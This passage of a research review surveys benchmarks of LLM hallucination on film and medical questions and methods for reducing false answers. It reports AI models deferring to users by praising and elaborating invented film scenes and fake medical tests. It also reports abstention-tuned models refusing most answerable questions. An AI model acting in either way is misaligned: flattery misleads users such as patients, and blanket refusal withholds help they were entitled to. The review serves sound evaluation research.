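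Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) entered a competition based on these questions, and their paper, *Honest AI*, gives separate figures for films. They ran Llama 3 8B on 100 questions in each condition. In half the conditions they added detailed instructions, including when to reply "I don't know" or "invalid question".

| Film questions, Llama 3 8B | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instructions, no search | 54% | 46% | 0% |
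| No added instructions, with search | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Added instructions, no search | 26% | 41% | 33% |
| Added instructions, with search | 35% | 55% | 10% |

With only 100 questions, each figure could easily be off by several points, so the first two rows show no real difference. The instructions had a much larger effect. Without a search, they cut right answers by 28 points and wrong answers by only 5, a net loss under almost any penalty for wrong answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model is very sensitive to how a prompt is laid out. When the instructions allowed the model to decline, adding search results cut refusals from 33% to 10%, and more of the additional answers were wrong than right. Joren and colleagues had found that extra text also reduced refusals in larger models.

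Two of the team's examples show how a search can mislead a model about films. When asked which film won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2004, the model answered *The Incredibles*, which came out in 2004 but won in 2005. The right answer was *Finding Nemo*. The ceremony honours the previous year's films, so the year a page gives with a title is often not the year of the award. The other example is Woody Allen's date of birth, which one page gave as 30 November 1935 and another as 1 December, so the model's answer depended on which page the search returned.

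Yang and colleagues also graded five commercial assistants that ran their own searches, including ChatGPT Plus and Copilot Pro. In 2024 these gave wrong answers to 16–25% of the questions across all subjects.

### Questions with a false premise

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. CRAG's example is a question about the name of Taylor Swift's rap album from before she turned to pop, although she had released no such album. CRAG has 96 film questions of this type, and a model gets credit only for replying "invalid question".

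Chen and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B to answer false-premise and comparison questions, and to reply "I don't know" to nearly everything else. The tuned model had a net score of 64.6 on false-premise questions in one of the competition's three tasks, the best of any team. A small model can evidently learn to recognise many false premises. But its overall score was only about 10 out of 100, because it declined most of the other questions.

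The competition's prompts warned models that a question might rest on a false assumption, but someone who misremembers a film gives no such warning and may not ask a factual question.

### False scenes from the model's own answers

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested this more natural situation with a method they call HAUNT. They chose 1,000 of the top-rated films on IMDb, each with ratings from at least 25,000 users, and five models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek Reasoner. Their developers have since replaced all of these. The test has three steps:

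1. Each model writes two true and two false statements about specific events in every film. This produced 20,000 statements, half of them supposedly false.
2. Each model receives all the statements without the labels and marks whether each event occurs in the film. It may also answer "I don't know".
3. In a new conversation about the film, a user names two favourite scenes. These are the two false events that the same model wrote in step 1.

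One of DeepSeek's false statements about *The Shawshank Redemption*, for example, was that the prisoner Red tries to escape in a laundry truck and ends up in solitary confinement. When a user named this as a favourite scene, DeepSeek called it "gut-wrenching" and explained why it was so powerful. GPT-5 had written that guards recapture the hero, Andy, soon after his escape. But when a user brought up that scene, GPT-5 replied that it didn't exist and described the real ending.

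Another model, Mistral Large, labelled whether each reply accepted the false scene. On 100 replies that people also labelled, its F1 score was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement.

In step 2, the models' verdicts matched the labels on 91% to 95% of all the statements, excluding those answered "I don't know". The figures in the table are slightly lower because "I don't know" counts as a miss there.

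| Model | Matched the labels, all statements | Matched the labels, own statements | Accepted its own false scenes from a user | Accepted after marking them false (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.1% | 92.5% | lowest of the five | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.4% | 98.7% | 13.3% | 11% |
| Grok 4 | 91.2% | 96.7% | 11.2% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.4% | 93.6% | 58.7% | 46% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 88.7% | 90.7% | 64.6% | 46% |

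### Deference as well as ignorance

A model might accept a false scene because it lacks the facts to reject it. It might also defer to the user, going along with a claim it would reject if asked directly whether it was true. The two explanations imply different results in step 2, and the last column of the table, calculated from the others, distinguishes them on that basis.

When Gemini labeled its own statements as true or false, it got 6.4% of the labels wrong. Half of the statements were false, so even if all the errors were on false statements, it misjudged at most 12.7% of those. Yet it accepted 58.7% of the false statements when a user presented them. Gemini therefore accepted at least 46% of the false statements after writing them as false and marking them as false. Chance variation between runs can explain some of this, but hardly all of it.

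Comparing models leads to the same conclusion. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored within a point of each other when judging statements about films, but Gemini accepted false scenes five times as often. If missing facts were the main cause, the two models should have accepted false scenes about equally often.

The difference probably arises because the two prompts make different replies likely. In step 2 the researchers tell the model to judge an event, and "No" is one of the listed replies. In step 3 the user assumes the scene exists and wants to talk about it, and in ordinary text a remark about a favourite scene usually leads to agreement. If the reply opens with "great pick", as Gemini's often did, the next words are most likely to explain why the scene is great. Preference training may reinforce the pattern if raters like agreeable replies. Dutta and colleagues did not test these causes,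 but the causes fit Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons that predict false answers promote compliance in general.

A model can praise a false scene and still correct it. One user described an ending to the Indian film *Sholay* in which a character regains his lost hands, and Gemini called it powerful before explaining that the film ends differently. The judge therefore had to disregard the praise when deciding whether the model had accepted the scene.

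Ignorance still plays a part. In a smaller trial with 162 of the most-cited research papers, the models matched 98% or more of the labels and also resisted false claims from the user. Firmer knowledge may have made them less deferential. But a claim about a paper's findings doesn't invite a compliment the way a favourite scene does, so the papers differ from the films in more than how well the models know them.

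HAUNT also lacks an important control. The user in step 3 described only false scenes, so a model that denied every scene would get a perfect score. The researchers could detect this only by having the user make the true statements as well. Another part of their study, which included films of both kinds, suggests that the problem is real.

### The scene with the Hitler reference

In this experiment, the user asks about a film and its best characters and scenes, then adds, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If necessary, the user follows up by insisting that the scene contains an explicit reference. When asked about *Good Will Hunting*, which has no such scene, GPT described one in plausible detail.

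A "yes" can be correct. Dutta and colleagues obtained scripts or subtitles for 998 of the films and found a spoken reference to Hitler in 11.6% of them. Some are war films, but the Indian comedy *3 Idiots* also counts because a character nicknames a strict father "Hitler". The next table gives the share of films for which each model confirmed a reference after one or both questions, and splits that share by whether the film contains one. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

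| Model | Confirmed, all films | Confirmed, films with a reference | Confirmed, films without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.2% | 30% | about 7% |
| Grok 4 | 39.3% | 77% | about 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.7% | 83% | about 52% |
| GPT-5 | 67.9% | 89% | about 65% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 77.3% | 96% | about 75% |

Most of the films in which Claude Opus 4 confirmed a reference do not contain one, although its overall rate of 9.2% is close to the true 11.6%. Only about 34 of the 92 films it picked contain a reference, and it did not confirm a reference in about 80 others that do. It invented far fewer scenes than the other models but also missed far more real ones.

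A model with no information about a film's dialogue would confirm the same share of films in both of the last columns. The gap between the columns is 43 percentage points for Grok 4, 31 for Gemini and between 21 and 24 for the other three. Gaps shrink when a model answers "yes" or "no" to nearly everything, so small differences between models mean little. But Claude mainly agreed less often than the other models, and it was clearly no better at telling the two kinds of film apart.

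The figures for films that refer to Hitler also overstate the models' accuracy. A model got credit for confirming that *3 Idiots* mentions Hitler even if it then invented the scene. For films that don't refer to him, some models made up dialogue, including lines in Hindi for Bollywood films. Grok 4 falsely attributed a line about Hitler's failure as a painter to the 2011 film *Rockstar*. Hitler did fail the entrance exam for Vienna's art academy, which makes the false quotation more convincing.

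The average rate of confirmation across the 12 models in this experiment rose from 41% after the first question to 53% after the second, when the user persisted. When the user asked instead about a time machine, which only 1.3% of the films mention, GPT-4o's rate rose from 15% to 49%. Newer models weren't consistently more resistant. GPT-5 confirmed Hitler references in 68% of the films, compared with 55% for GPT-4o.

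GPT-5 did much worse here than with its own false scenes, of which it accepted only 13%. This is probably because a false plot event contradicts something the model can recall, such as how the film ends, while a passing remark doesn't, so the model would need to have stored the whole script to rule it out. When a model lacks the information to check a claim, its tendency to agree has more influence on the answer.

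### Bollywood and the missing answer key

Dutta and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the five models agreed with one another in step 2. Fleiss' kappa has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges. Agreement was 0.76 for Hollywood films, 0.69 for films from elsewhere and 0.59 for Bollywood films. For many Hollywood films, all 100 verdicts (five models on 20 statements) matched the labels. Fewer verdicts matched for well-known Indian films such as *Dil Chahta Hai* and for *A Separation*, an award-winning Iranian film.

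The researchers suggest that the models have less consistent knowledge of Bollywood, and that developers should prioritize retrieval for such films. This is plausible, since much of the training text is in English and probably covers Hollywood more. But the labels also came from models. If a model gets a Bollywood plot wrong when writing its statements, an event labelled false may really occur in the film. Models that correctly mark it as true will then lower both the agreement and their own scores.

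A comparison within the GPT family suggests that a model's score can depend heavily on which model wrote the labels. GPT-5 matched 99% of its own labels and 93% of GPT-4o's, but only 62% of those written by GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, matched only 84% of its own labels. Many of GPT-5's mismatches with it are probably GPT-OSS's mistakes or cases where GPT-5 declined to judge, but they still lower GPT-5's score.

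The missing answer key affects step 3 as well. When a model accepts a scene it earlier called false, it has contradicted itself, but Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it gave in to a false claim or corrected its own earlier error. Agreement between models doesn't settle this, because they may share the same mistake. A person with experience in film journalism checked the examples printed in the paper, but not the 20,000 statements. The researchers already had scripts or subtitles for almost every film, so checking a random sample of the statements against them would give a much better estimate of how many labels are wrong.

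### What a fair comparison with medicine would need

None of these film tests covers medicine. *Head-to-Tail* compares films with books, academic research and general subjects. GPT-4 did best on films, with 42% right, and worst on academic research, with 10%. CRAG covers films, finance, sport and music, and HAUNT covers films, novels and research papers. Comparing their results with scores from a separate medical test would not isolate the effect of the subject, because the models, dates, question difficulty and scoring would also differ.

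A fair comparison of medicine and film would test the same models with the same settings, using questions that match in form. The year a film came out could be paired with the year a regulator approved a drug, and a film's production company with a drug's manufacturer. These medical facts are as settled as film credits. Questions about treatment would need a separate set in which several doctors agreed on each answer, so that disputes over the right answer didn't count as model errors.

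Film facts and medical facts are harder to match by rarity. A film with 500 votes on IMDb has no obvious equivalent among drugs, and prescription counts don't measure how often people write about a drug. It would be best to use an open model whose training text researchers can search, and to pair each film fact with a medical fact that appears about as often in that text. For commercial models, they would have to fall back on something like page views, which exist for both subjects.

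The test would also need about 1,100 questions in each subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 25%. With 100 film questions per condition, as in Chen and colleagues' study, it could reliably detect only a much larger difference.

A test of deference would need users to state true and false claims equally often about medicine and film, and in the same tone. If a patient says that a leaflet recommends taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the matching film claim should be equally plain, such as that a certain person wrote the score, rather than a remark about a favourite scene. Graders would also have to separate "I don't know" from "ask your doctor". Developers may train models to be cautious about health regardless of what the models know, so graders who counted both replies as abstentions could mistake that caution for an awareness of missing knowledge.

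## Evidence from medicine

Tests of medical accuracy differ mainly in what the model receives. Some are closed-book, some put an invented disease or blood test into an otherwise ordinary description of a patient, and some supply a record of a consultation and ask for a summary. Published error rates range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because the tasks differ in difficulty and partly because researchers count different things as errors.

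### Exam questions with no right answer

In *Med-HALT*, Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023) built an early test from multiple-choice medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. In one version, they replaced the right option with "none of the above". In another, they suggested a randomly chosen option and asked the model whether it was right. They also wrote or generated 1,858 fake questions for the model to recognise. Four other tests required the model to match articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, with their titles or links from memory.

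All the models are long out of date. The largest Llama 2 model recognised 97% of the fake questions, but its chat version recognised only 5%. The chat version often failed to use the required answer format on the other exam tests, but not on the fake questions, so formatting doesn't explain the gap. Pal and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and preference training made hallucination worse, especially in the Llama models.

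The evidence is still weak, because a model that labeled every question fake would score 100%. Falcon, another open model, scored over 99% before and after tuning. It also scored exactly 40.46% on three of the four PubMed tests, which suggests it gave the same reply to every item. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reused several of these tests in its 2025 evaluation.

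### Can people spot a false answer?

Exam questions are tidier than the ones patients ask. For *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues collected 2,077 health questions from three public datasets. Members of the public sent in 936 of them, including one from an airport worker who asked when it was safe to go back to work with shingles. Medical experts wrote the rest from articles on a health website.

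The study doesn't measure how often chat models answer such questions wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to write false answers to about three-quarters of the questions, using three types of error:

- A fact-conflicting answer contradicts established facts. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave long exposure to cold air as the main cause of pneumonia.
- A context-conflicting answer contradicts itself. In one, GPT-3.5 named fresh fruit and vegetables as the main causes of food allergies, then recommended eating them to reduce the risk.
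- An input-conflicting answer doesn't fit the question. When the question was what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, GPT-3.5 wrote only that hydrogen peroxide can damage you.

The last example is unhelpful but not false, so it wouldn't count as a hallucination under the definition used here.

Thirty people with medical training, thirty without and three language models then tried to identify the false answers. For the largest set of questions, the published accuracy and recall imply that GPT-4 caught about 47% of the false answers, people without medical training about 59% and those with it 78%. All three accepted around nine in ten of the sound answers. A patient who checked a false answer with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, would therefore have had about an even chance of being warned.

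Agarwal and colleagues report that experts agreed with the intended labels with a kappa of 0.83, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' results in the detection test. That kappa would require them to match roughly 90% of the labels, but they were right on only 59% to 81% of the answers, depending on the set of questions. Either the experts were less reliable than the kappa suggests, or some of the labels were wrong.

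*MedHallu* (2025) is a test containing 10,000 medical questions with false answers. Models had the most trouble with false answers that closely resembled the truth, and they were more precise when they could reply "not sure". When the researchers supplied relevant knowledge, general models could outperform ones tuned on medicine.

### Long biomedical answers

In *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) measured the errors that models make when they are not told to be wrong. They used GPT-4 to write 8,573 questions from 2,519 biomedical papers, on subjects from anatomy to surgery. They scored each model's long answers much as FActScore does. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and a search-backed version of Llama 3 8B judged each claim.

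GPT-4o scored 93.7%. Among the open models, scores ranged from 73.6% for MPT 7B to 90.0% for the largest Qwen 2 model (72 billion weights). Size mattered much more among small models than large ones. Qwen 2's score rose by almost 13 points from half a billion to 7 billion weights, but by only about one more point from 7 billion to 72 billion.

Even with a score of 93.7%, many answers contain an error. If an answer made 20 claims, each with an independent 93.7% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 27%.

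The comparison between GPT-4o and the open models isn't quite fair. Seo and colleagues used versions of the open models that had only been pre-trained, so they sometimes continued a question as if it came from a research paper. When asked how common cystic lymphangioma is in newborns, one model began to describe a hospital's review of 215,077 births. Like FActScore, the score leaves out replies such as "I don't know".

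### Conversations about clinical guidelines

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by requiring models to cite their sources. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from guidelines published before 2023, such as those from NICE, which issues treatment guidance for England's health service. One question asks how protein kinase inhibitors work against cancer, what they typically target and how this affects their use.

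Another model plays the part of the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. A judging system then checks the medical, legal and research answers in four steps:

1. It extracts claims that the model supported with a citation.
2. It searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds.
3. It downloads web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

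A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. The hallucination rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number checked, so the denominator includes correct claims, unlike in AA-Omniscience. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per field and checked up to five claims per reply, for at most 1,500 medical claims per model. For programming, they counted replies containing an error rather than individual claims, so the four-field average combines two units.

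| Model and setting | Medical guidelines | Average of four fields |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 92.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 83.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 72.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 74.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.2% | 30.2% |
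| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 88.1% | 76.8% |

Without search, the models did worse on medicine than their averages suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a 60% failure rate because it failed far less often on law (45%) and programming (26%) than on medicine. Search cut its medical failure rate by almost two-thirds, to about its average with search. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's medical failure rate by 9 points but made no real difference to GPT-5.2's. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models.

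The 86% medical rate in *HalluHard* can include true claims, because a claim fails if the model attributes it to the wrong document. A claim with several parts also fails if the source supports only some of them. In *DAHL*, a claim could pass if the checker found support for it anywhere on the web. Without search, a model in *HalluHard* has to recall both the fact and a document that contains it. These differences largely explain how an older model could score 94% on *DAHL* while a newer one failed most of its checks on *HalluHard*.

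The judge makes mistakes too. Fan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims about research papers. It agreed with them on 97% of decisions about whether a source existed and 88% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. Errors at this level can't account for medical rates above 70%, but they could shift a rate of 29% by several points. The comparison didn't cover the judge's medical verdicts.

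### Real sources that don't support the claim

A chat model might recommend a dose of warfarin and cite a NICE guideline that does not exist, or one that exists but does not cover that dose. A doctor who just checks that the link opens would catch only the first error.

Fan and colleagues give separate figures for these errors in the research-paper domain. The share of claims that cited a real source which didn't support them is the overall hallucination rate minus the share with a faulty reference.

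| Model | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28% | 47% | 75% |
| The same, with search | 6% | 46% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 84% |
| The same, with search | 7% | 23% | 30% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's faulty references but hardly changed the share of its claims that misrepresented a real source. Claude improved on both with search. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed because Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open. A model that reads only a search result and an abstract can cite the right paper and still get its details wrong.

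Fan and colleagues report that unsupported claims were also much more common than faulty references in medicine, though they don't give the same breakdown. Clinical guidelines are often long and give different advice for different groups of patients, so a model could easily cite the right guideline for the wrong group.

### Errors in later turns

Hallucination rates rose in later turns of the medical, legal and research conversations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model treating its earlier mistakes as part of the conversation it has to continue. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in a first reply reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

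Most faulty references didn't reappear, so direct repetition may explain only part of the increase. The follow-up questions were also more specific, and a specific question about a guideline is more likely to concern a detail that the model hasn't stored. Error rates fell in programming, where later questions narrowed the task, for example to fixing one function. To separate the effects of repetition and specificity, researchers would need to ask the same follow-up questions after a corrected first reply.

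### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also tested whether models make up more about things that don't exist or about real things that few people have written about. They asked short questions about artworks and research papers, using the same wording for real and made-up ones. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", a made-up work by the made-up artist Aisha K. Belmonte.

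The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and gave more false answers when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title does not appear in training text, while an obscure one appears often enough to make an answer seem possible. Their explanation fits Anthropic's finding that a partly familiar name can suppress a model's refusal.

None of these questions directly tested medical knowledge, although one asked for the identifier of a paper on blood plasma donors that had been cited only six times. If the pattern holds in medicine, a patient who asks about their rare disease is more likely to get a false answer than someone who asks about a disease that doesn't exist. A false answer to the patient would be the worse failure, since only the patient needs the information.

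### Invented tests and symptoms

Models do much worse with invented medical details when a prompt presents them as real. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short patient descriptions. Each contained one made-up test, physical sign or disease, which physicians had confirmed was fictitious. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a sign called "cardiac spiral sign".

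The models accepted and elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A summary of the research by Respan, a software company, says the rate was 53% for GPT-4o under the default prompt, and that the overall rate fell to 44.2% when Omar and colleagues added a one-line caution to the prompt. Removing the randomness from the models' output made no significant difference. A model that always picks the most probable word will still describe a fictitious test if that is the most probable continuation.

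This seems to conflict with the result for invented works of art, but the tasks differ. Fan and colleagues asked directly about the invented item, whereas Omar and colleagues placed an invented test among ordinary symptoms and results, so a model could continue in the style of a normal case discussion without assessing whether the test existed. As with the false film scenes, the wording of a prompt can make agreement likely even when a direct question would produce a denial.

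Like the test with false film scenes, the experiment had no control with true details, so the caution might also have made models doubt real but rare findings. To measure that, the researchers would need matching descriptions with real findings in place of the invented ones.

Newer models aren't necessarily better at rejecting invented details. Respan also describes a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65% of cases and GPT-4o in 53%. GPT-5 had also agreed more often than GPT-4o when users asked about Hitler references in films.

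### Summaries of consultations

A model that summarises a consultation works from a record of what the doctor and patient said, so it doesn't have to recall medical facts. Reviewers can check the summary against the same record without settling any medical dispute. They look for inventions, which are statements the record doesn't support, and omissions, which are important facts the summary leaves out.

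Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. The abstract gives an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The invention rate corresponds to about 191 sentences.

These rates are lower than those in the closed-book tests, but a clinical note has many sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of being invented, about 36% of notes would contain at least one invented sentence. The real share would be lower if errors clustered in the same notes.

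According to Respan's summary, the study classed 44% of inventions as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. A fifth of the inventions were in the "plan" section of the note, which lists next steps such as new prescriptions or tests. Multiplying the overall error rates by the shares classed as major gives about 0.65% for major inventions and 0.58% for major omissions. The two figures may not have the same denominator, because an omission isn't a sentence in the note, but they suggest that checking only for false statements would miss much of the risk.

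Asgari and colleagues report that changing the prompts and the workflow reduced major errors below the published rates for notes written by people. Those rates come from earlier studies, so differences in the consultations or in what counted as a major error could affect the comparison.

Other tasks with supplied records have produced much higher rates. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for four small models that summarised reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a blocked artery. Of these errors, 45% gave the wrong side for the vessel and 31% gave the wrong vessel as reopened. The reports contained the correct details, but also many similar terms, which the models apparently mixed up.

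Recommending a treatment from a patient's record is even harder. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, single models had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5% on stroke cases. Dividing the work among several models reduced these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because researchers count different units. One invented sentence in a 30-sentence note gives an error rate of about 3% if they count sentences and 100% if they count notes. Studies also differ in the models, the records and the definition of an error, so a hospital that uses a different model or longer records may not get the low rate that one study reports.

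### How much harm an error could do

Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that error rates count a made-up citation the same as a made-up treatment protocol, although they would have very different effects on a clinician who acted on them. They tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist, and sorted the errors by whether they affected clinical care, practical matters or the reliability of the information.

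Which of two models ranks higher can depend on whether errors are counted equally or weighted by how dangerous they are. Suppose that in 100 answers, one model invents ten citations and another invents five doses. The first has twice the error rate, but most doctors would presumably consider the second more dangerous.

Few studies measure harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which only one analysed the risks to patients and only two tested a model on data from another institution. Reviewers did rate patient safety in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, giving model-written notes 4.06 out of 5 and doctors' notes 4.50. The model's notes also scored lower for correctness, at 4.52 compared with 4.90.

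*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found that only 2 of the 11 studies it reviewed had counted hallucinations. One of these found none in 60 answers to questions from carers. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate that would matter in daily use. A model with a true error rate of 5% would still have about a 5% chance of giving 60 answers without an error.

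### OpenAI's figures for health answers

When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026, it announced that the model had produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in internal tests on high-stakes prompts. These prompts covered subjects such as medicine, law and finance, but the announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), gives no separate result for medicine.

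It also doesn't give the rates behind the percentage. A 52.5% reduction could be a fall from 20% of claims being false to 9.5%, or from 1% to just under 0.5%. A hospital would need to know which was closer to the truth, because the first would leave about one claim in ten false and the second about one in 200.

Shorter answers could account for part of the improvement. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the new model uses about 30% fewer words. Suppose the old model made 100 claims on a set of prompts, 10 of them false, and the new one made 70, 4.75 of them false. The number of false claims would have fallen by 52.5%, but the share of claims that were false would have fallen by only about a third, from 10% to 6.8%. OpenAI's wording doesn't establish whether it compared counts or shares.

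OpenAI also says that the new model is better at deciding when to search the web. In *HalluHard*, search reduced medical failures far more than reasoning did, so more frequent searching could produce a large improvement even if the model's stored knowledge stayed the same. Users would still benefit, but less in a product that runs the same model without search.

A second figure in the announcement is a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. These conversations are a useful test, but they favour a new model if the comparison uses the answers that users flagged. Answers vary between attempts, so even the old model would probably avoid some of those errors on a second try.

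DataNorth lists smaller gains on two health tests. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4 on HealthBench, up from 49.6, and 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, up from 32.9. HealthBench grades health conversations on accuracy and on other qualities such as completeness, so the score could rise only modestly even if the model made far fewer false claims.

Independent results for the same model family look less favourable. The larger GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 85.5% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 36.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. But GPT-5.5's rate isn't specific to health, and it mainly reflects how seldom the model declined to answer. An outside test of OpenAI's claim would need to run both Instant models on the same medical questions, with the same access to search, and report how many claims each made.

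### Guidelines that change or disagree

Sometimes it isn't clear which medical answer a test should count as false. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an influential panel of experts, lowered the age at which it recommends starting routine breast cancer screening from 50 to 40. The health service in England still invites women from about 50. If a user asks a model when to start screening, the answer "50" is right in England, out of date in the United States and incomplete if the user hasn't said where she lives.

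Each of the closed-book tests would handle this differently. *MEDHALU* compares answers with references from collections published in 2017 and 2019, so it could mark the new American advice as wrong. *DAHL* has a model search the web and return a single verdict, which might depend on whether the search found an American or a British page. *HalluHard* checks a claim against the source that the model cites, so it can identify unsupported advice but not outdated advice. It would pass "50" with a citation to the old American recommendation.

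The tests that use invented details or supplied records mostly avoid the problem, because no guideline recommends "serum neurostatin" and the record of a consultation settles what the patient said. But they do so by leaving out many of the questions patients care about most, such as which of two treatments is better.

For those questions, testers could attach a country and a date to each question and accept any answer supported by a guideline in force there at that time. Where current guidelines disagree, the best answer would explain the disagreement. A model that presented one side as settled would be overclaiming, even if it cited a real guideline accurately. Doctors would also have to review the answer key regularly, because a new guideline could make correct answers wrong.

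## Methods that reduce false answers

Developers can try to prevent false answers by changing a model's data and training, or correct them in its finished output. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) calls the first approach "prevention" and the second "mitigation". Self-distillation and partial freezing, described earlier, protect facts that a model already has. Most other methods change whether the model answers, so they can remove right answers along with wrong ones.

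### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Abstention training starts by finding out which questions a model gets wrong. *R-Tuning* (2023) is the best-known method of this kind. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version with three steps:

1. They had the model answer each training question 256 times, with some randomness.
2. If none of the 256 answers was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know".
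3. They kept the reference answers to all the other questions and tuned the model on the mixture.

This avoids the mismatch that Schulman described, because no example trains the model to state a fact that it couldn't already produce. The main version of the original method trains a model to answer and express its uncertainty at the same time, and only a variant, R-Tuning-R, trains it to refuse outright. The comparisons below use versions that train the model to refuse.

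The method addresses the limits of a model's stored knowledge, while BeInfo and uncertainty-sensitive tuning, covered earlier, apply a similar idea to supplied text. When Wei and colleagues used the method to tune Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers fell from 53% to 34% across four sets of closed-book questions, but right answers also fell, from 32% to 20%.

The results were much worse on kinds of question not used in tuning. On school mathematics problems, the untuned model got 83% right, while the tuned one declined 91% and got 2% right. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on multiple-choice science questions, where R-Tuning cut right answers from 82% to 10%. The model seems to have learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of question, whether or not it could answer them.

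Chen and colleagues used a cruder rule for Honest AI, the competition entry described earlier. They relabelled questions based on their type, without testing which ones the model got wrong.

On 323 competition questions, the tuned model answered 15.2% correctly and 5.6% incorrectly, and declined to answer 79.3%. It made few errors, but it also declined to name the 2010 film that Christopher Nolan directed, although a model of that size very likely has *Inception* in its stored knowledge.

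The team then tried sending film questions to an untuned Llama 3 8B with web search results. This version named *Inception*, but when asked for the producers of *Paul Blart: Mall Cop*, it listed three people, only one of whom was in the reference answer. On 300 questions, the change added about eight right answers and four wrong ones. Relabelling by question type can't teach a model which films or drugs it has facts about, and the team tested it only on the competition's questions.

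An older method trains a model to make more accurate claims instead of teaching it to decline. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each prompt and ranked them by how accurate their claims appeared to be. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the higher-ranked answers. One version of the ranking checked claims against a reference text, and the other measured how consistently the model gave the same fact when asked again.

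Their best models had a 58% lower error rate than the chat version of Llama 2 7B in biographies, and a 40% lower one in answers to medical questions. The team tuned for these two kinds of text, so the figures aren't evidence that the gains carry over to other fields. Ranking by consistency also favours a false claim if the model always repeats it.

### Rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

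Relabelled examples describe what a model could answer before tuning began. A reward can respond to what the model does during training. TruthRL uses

- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −1 for a wrong answer

For each training question, the software samples a group of answers and compares each reward with the group's average. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one refusal. If the reward were −1 for everything except a right answer, the two would tie and the model would learn nothing from them. TruthRL gives the refusal a reward of 0, so the average is −0.5 and the refusal becomes more likely. In a group with one right answer and one refusal, the average is 0.5, so the refusal becomes less likely.

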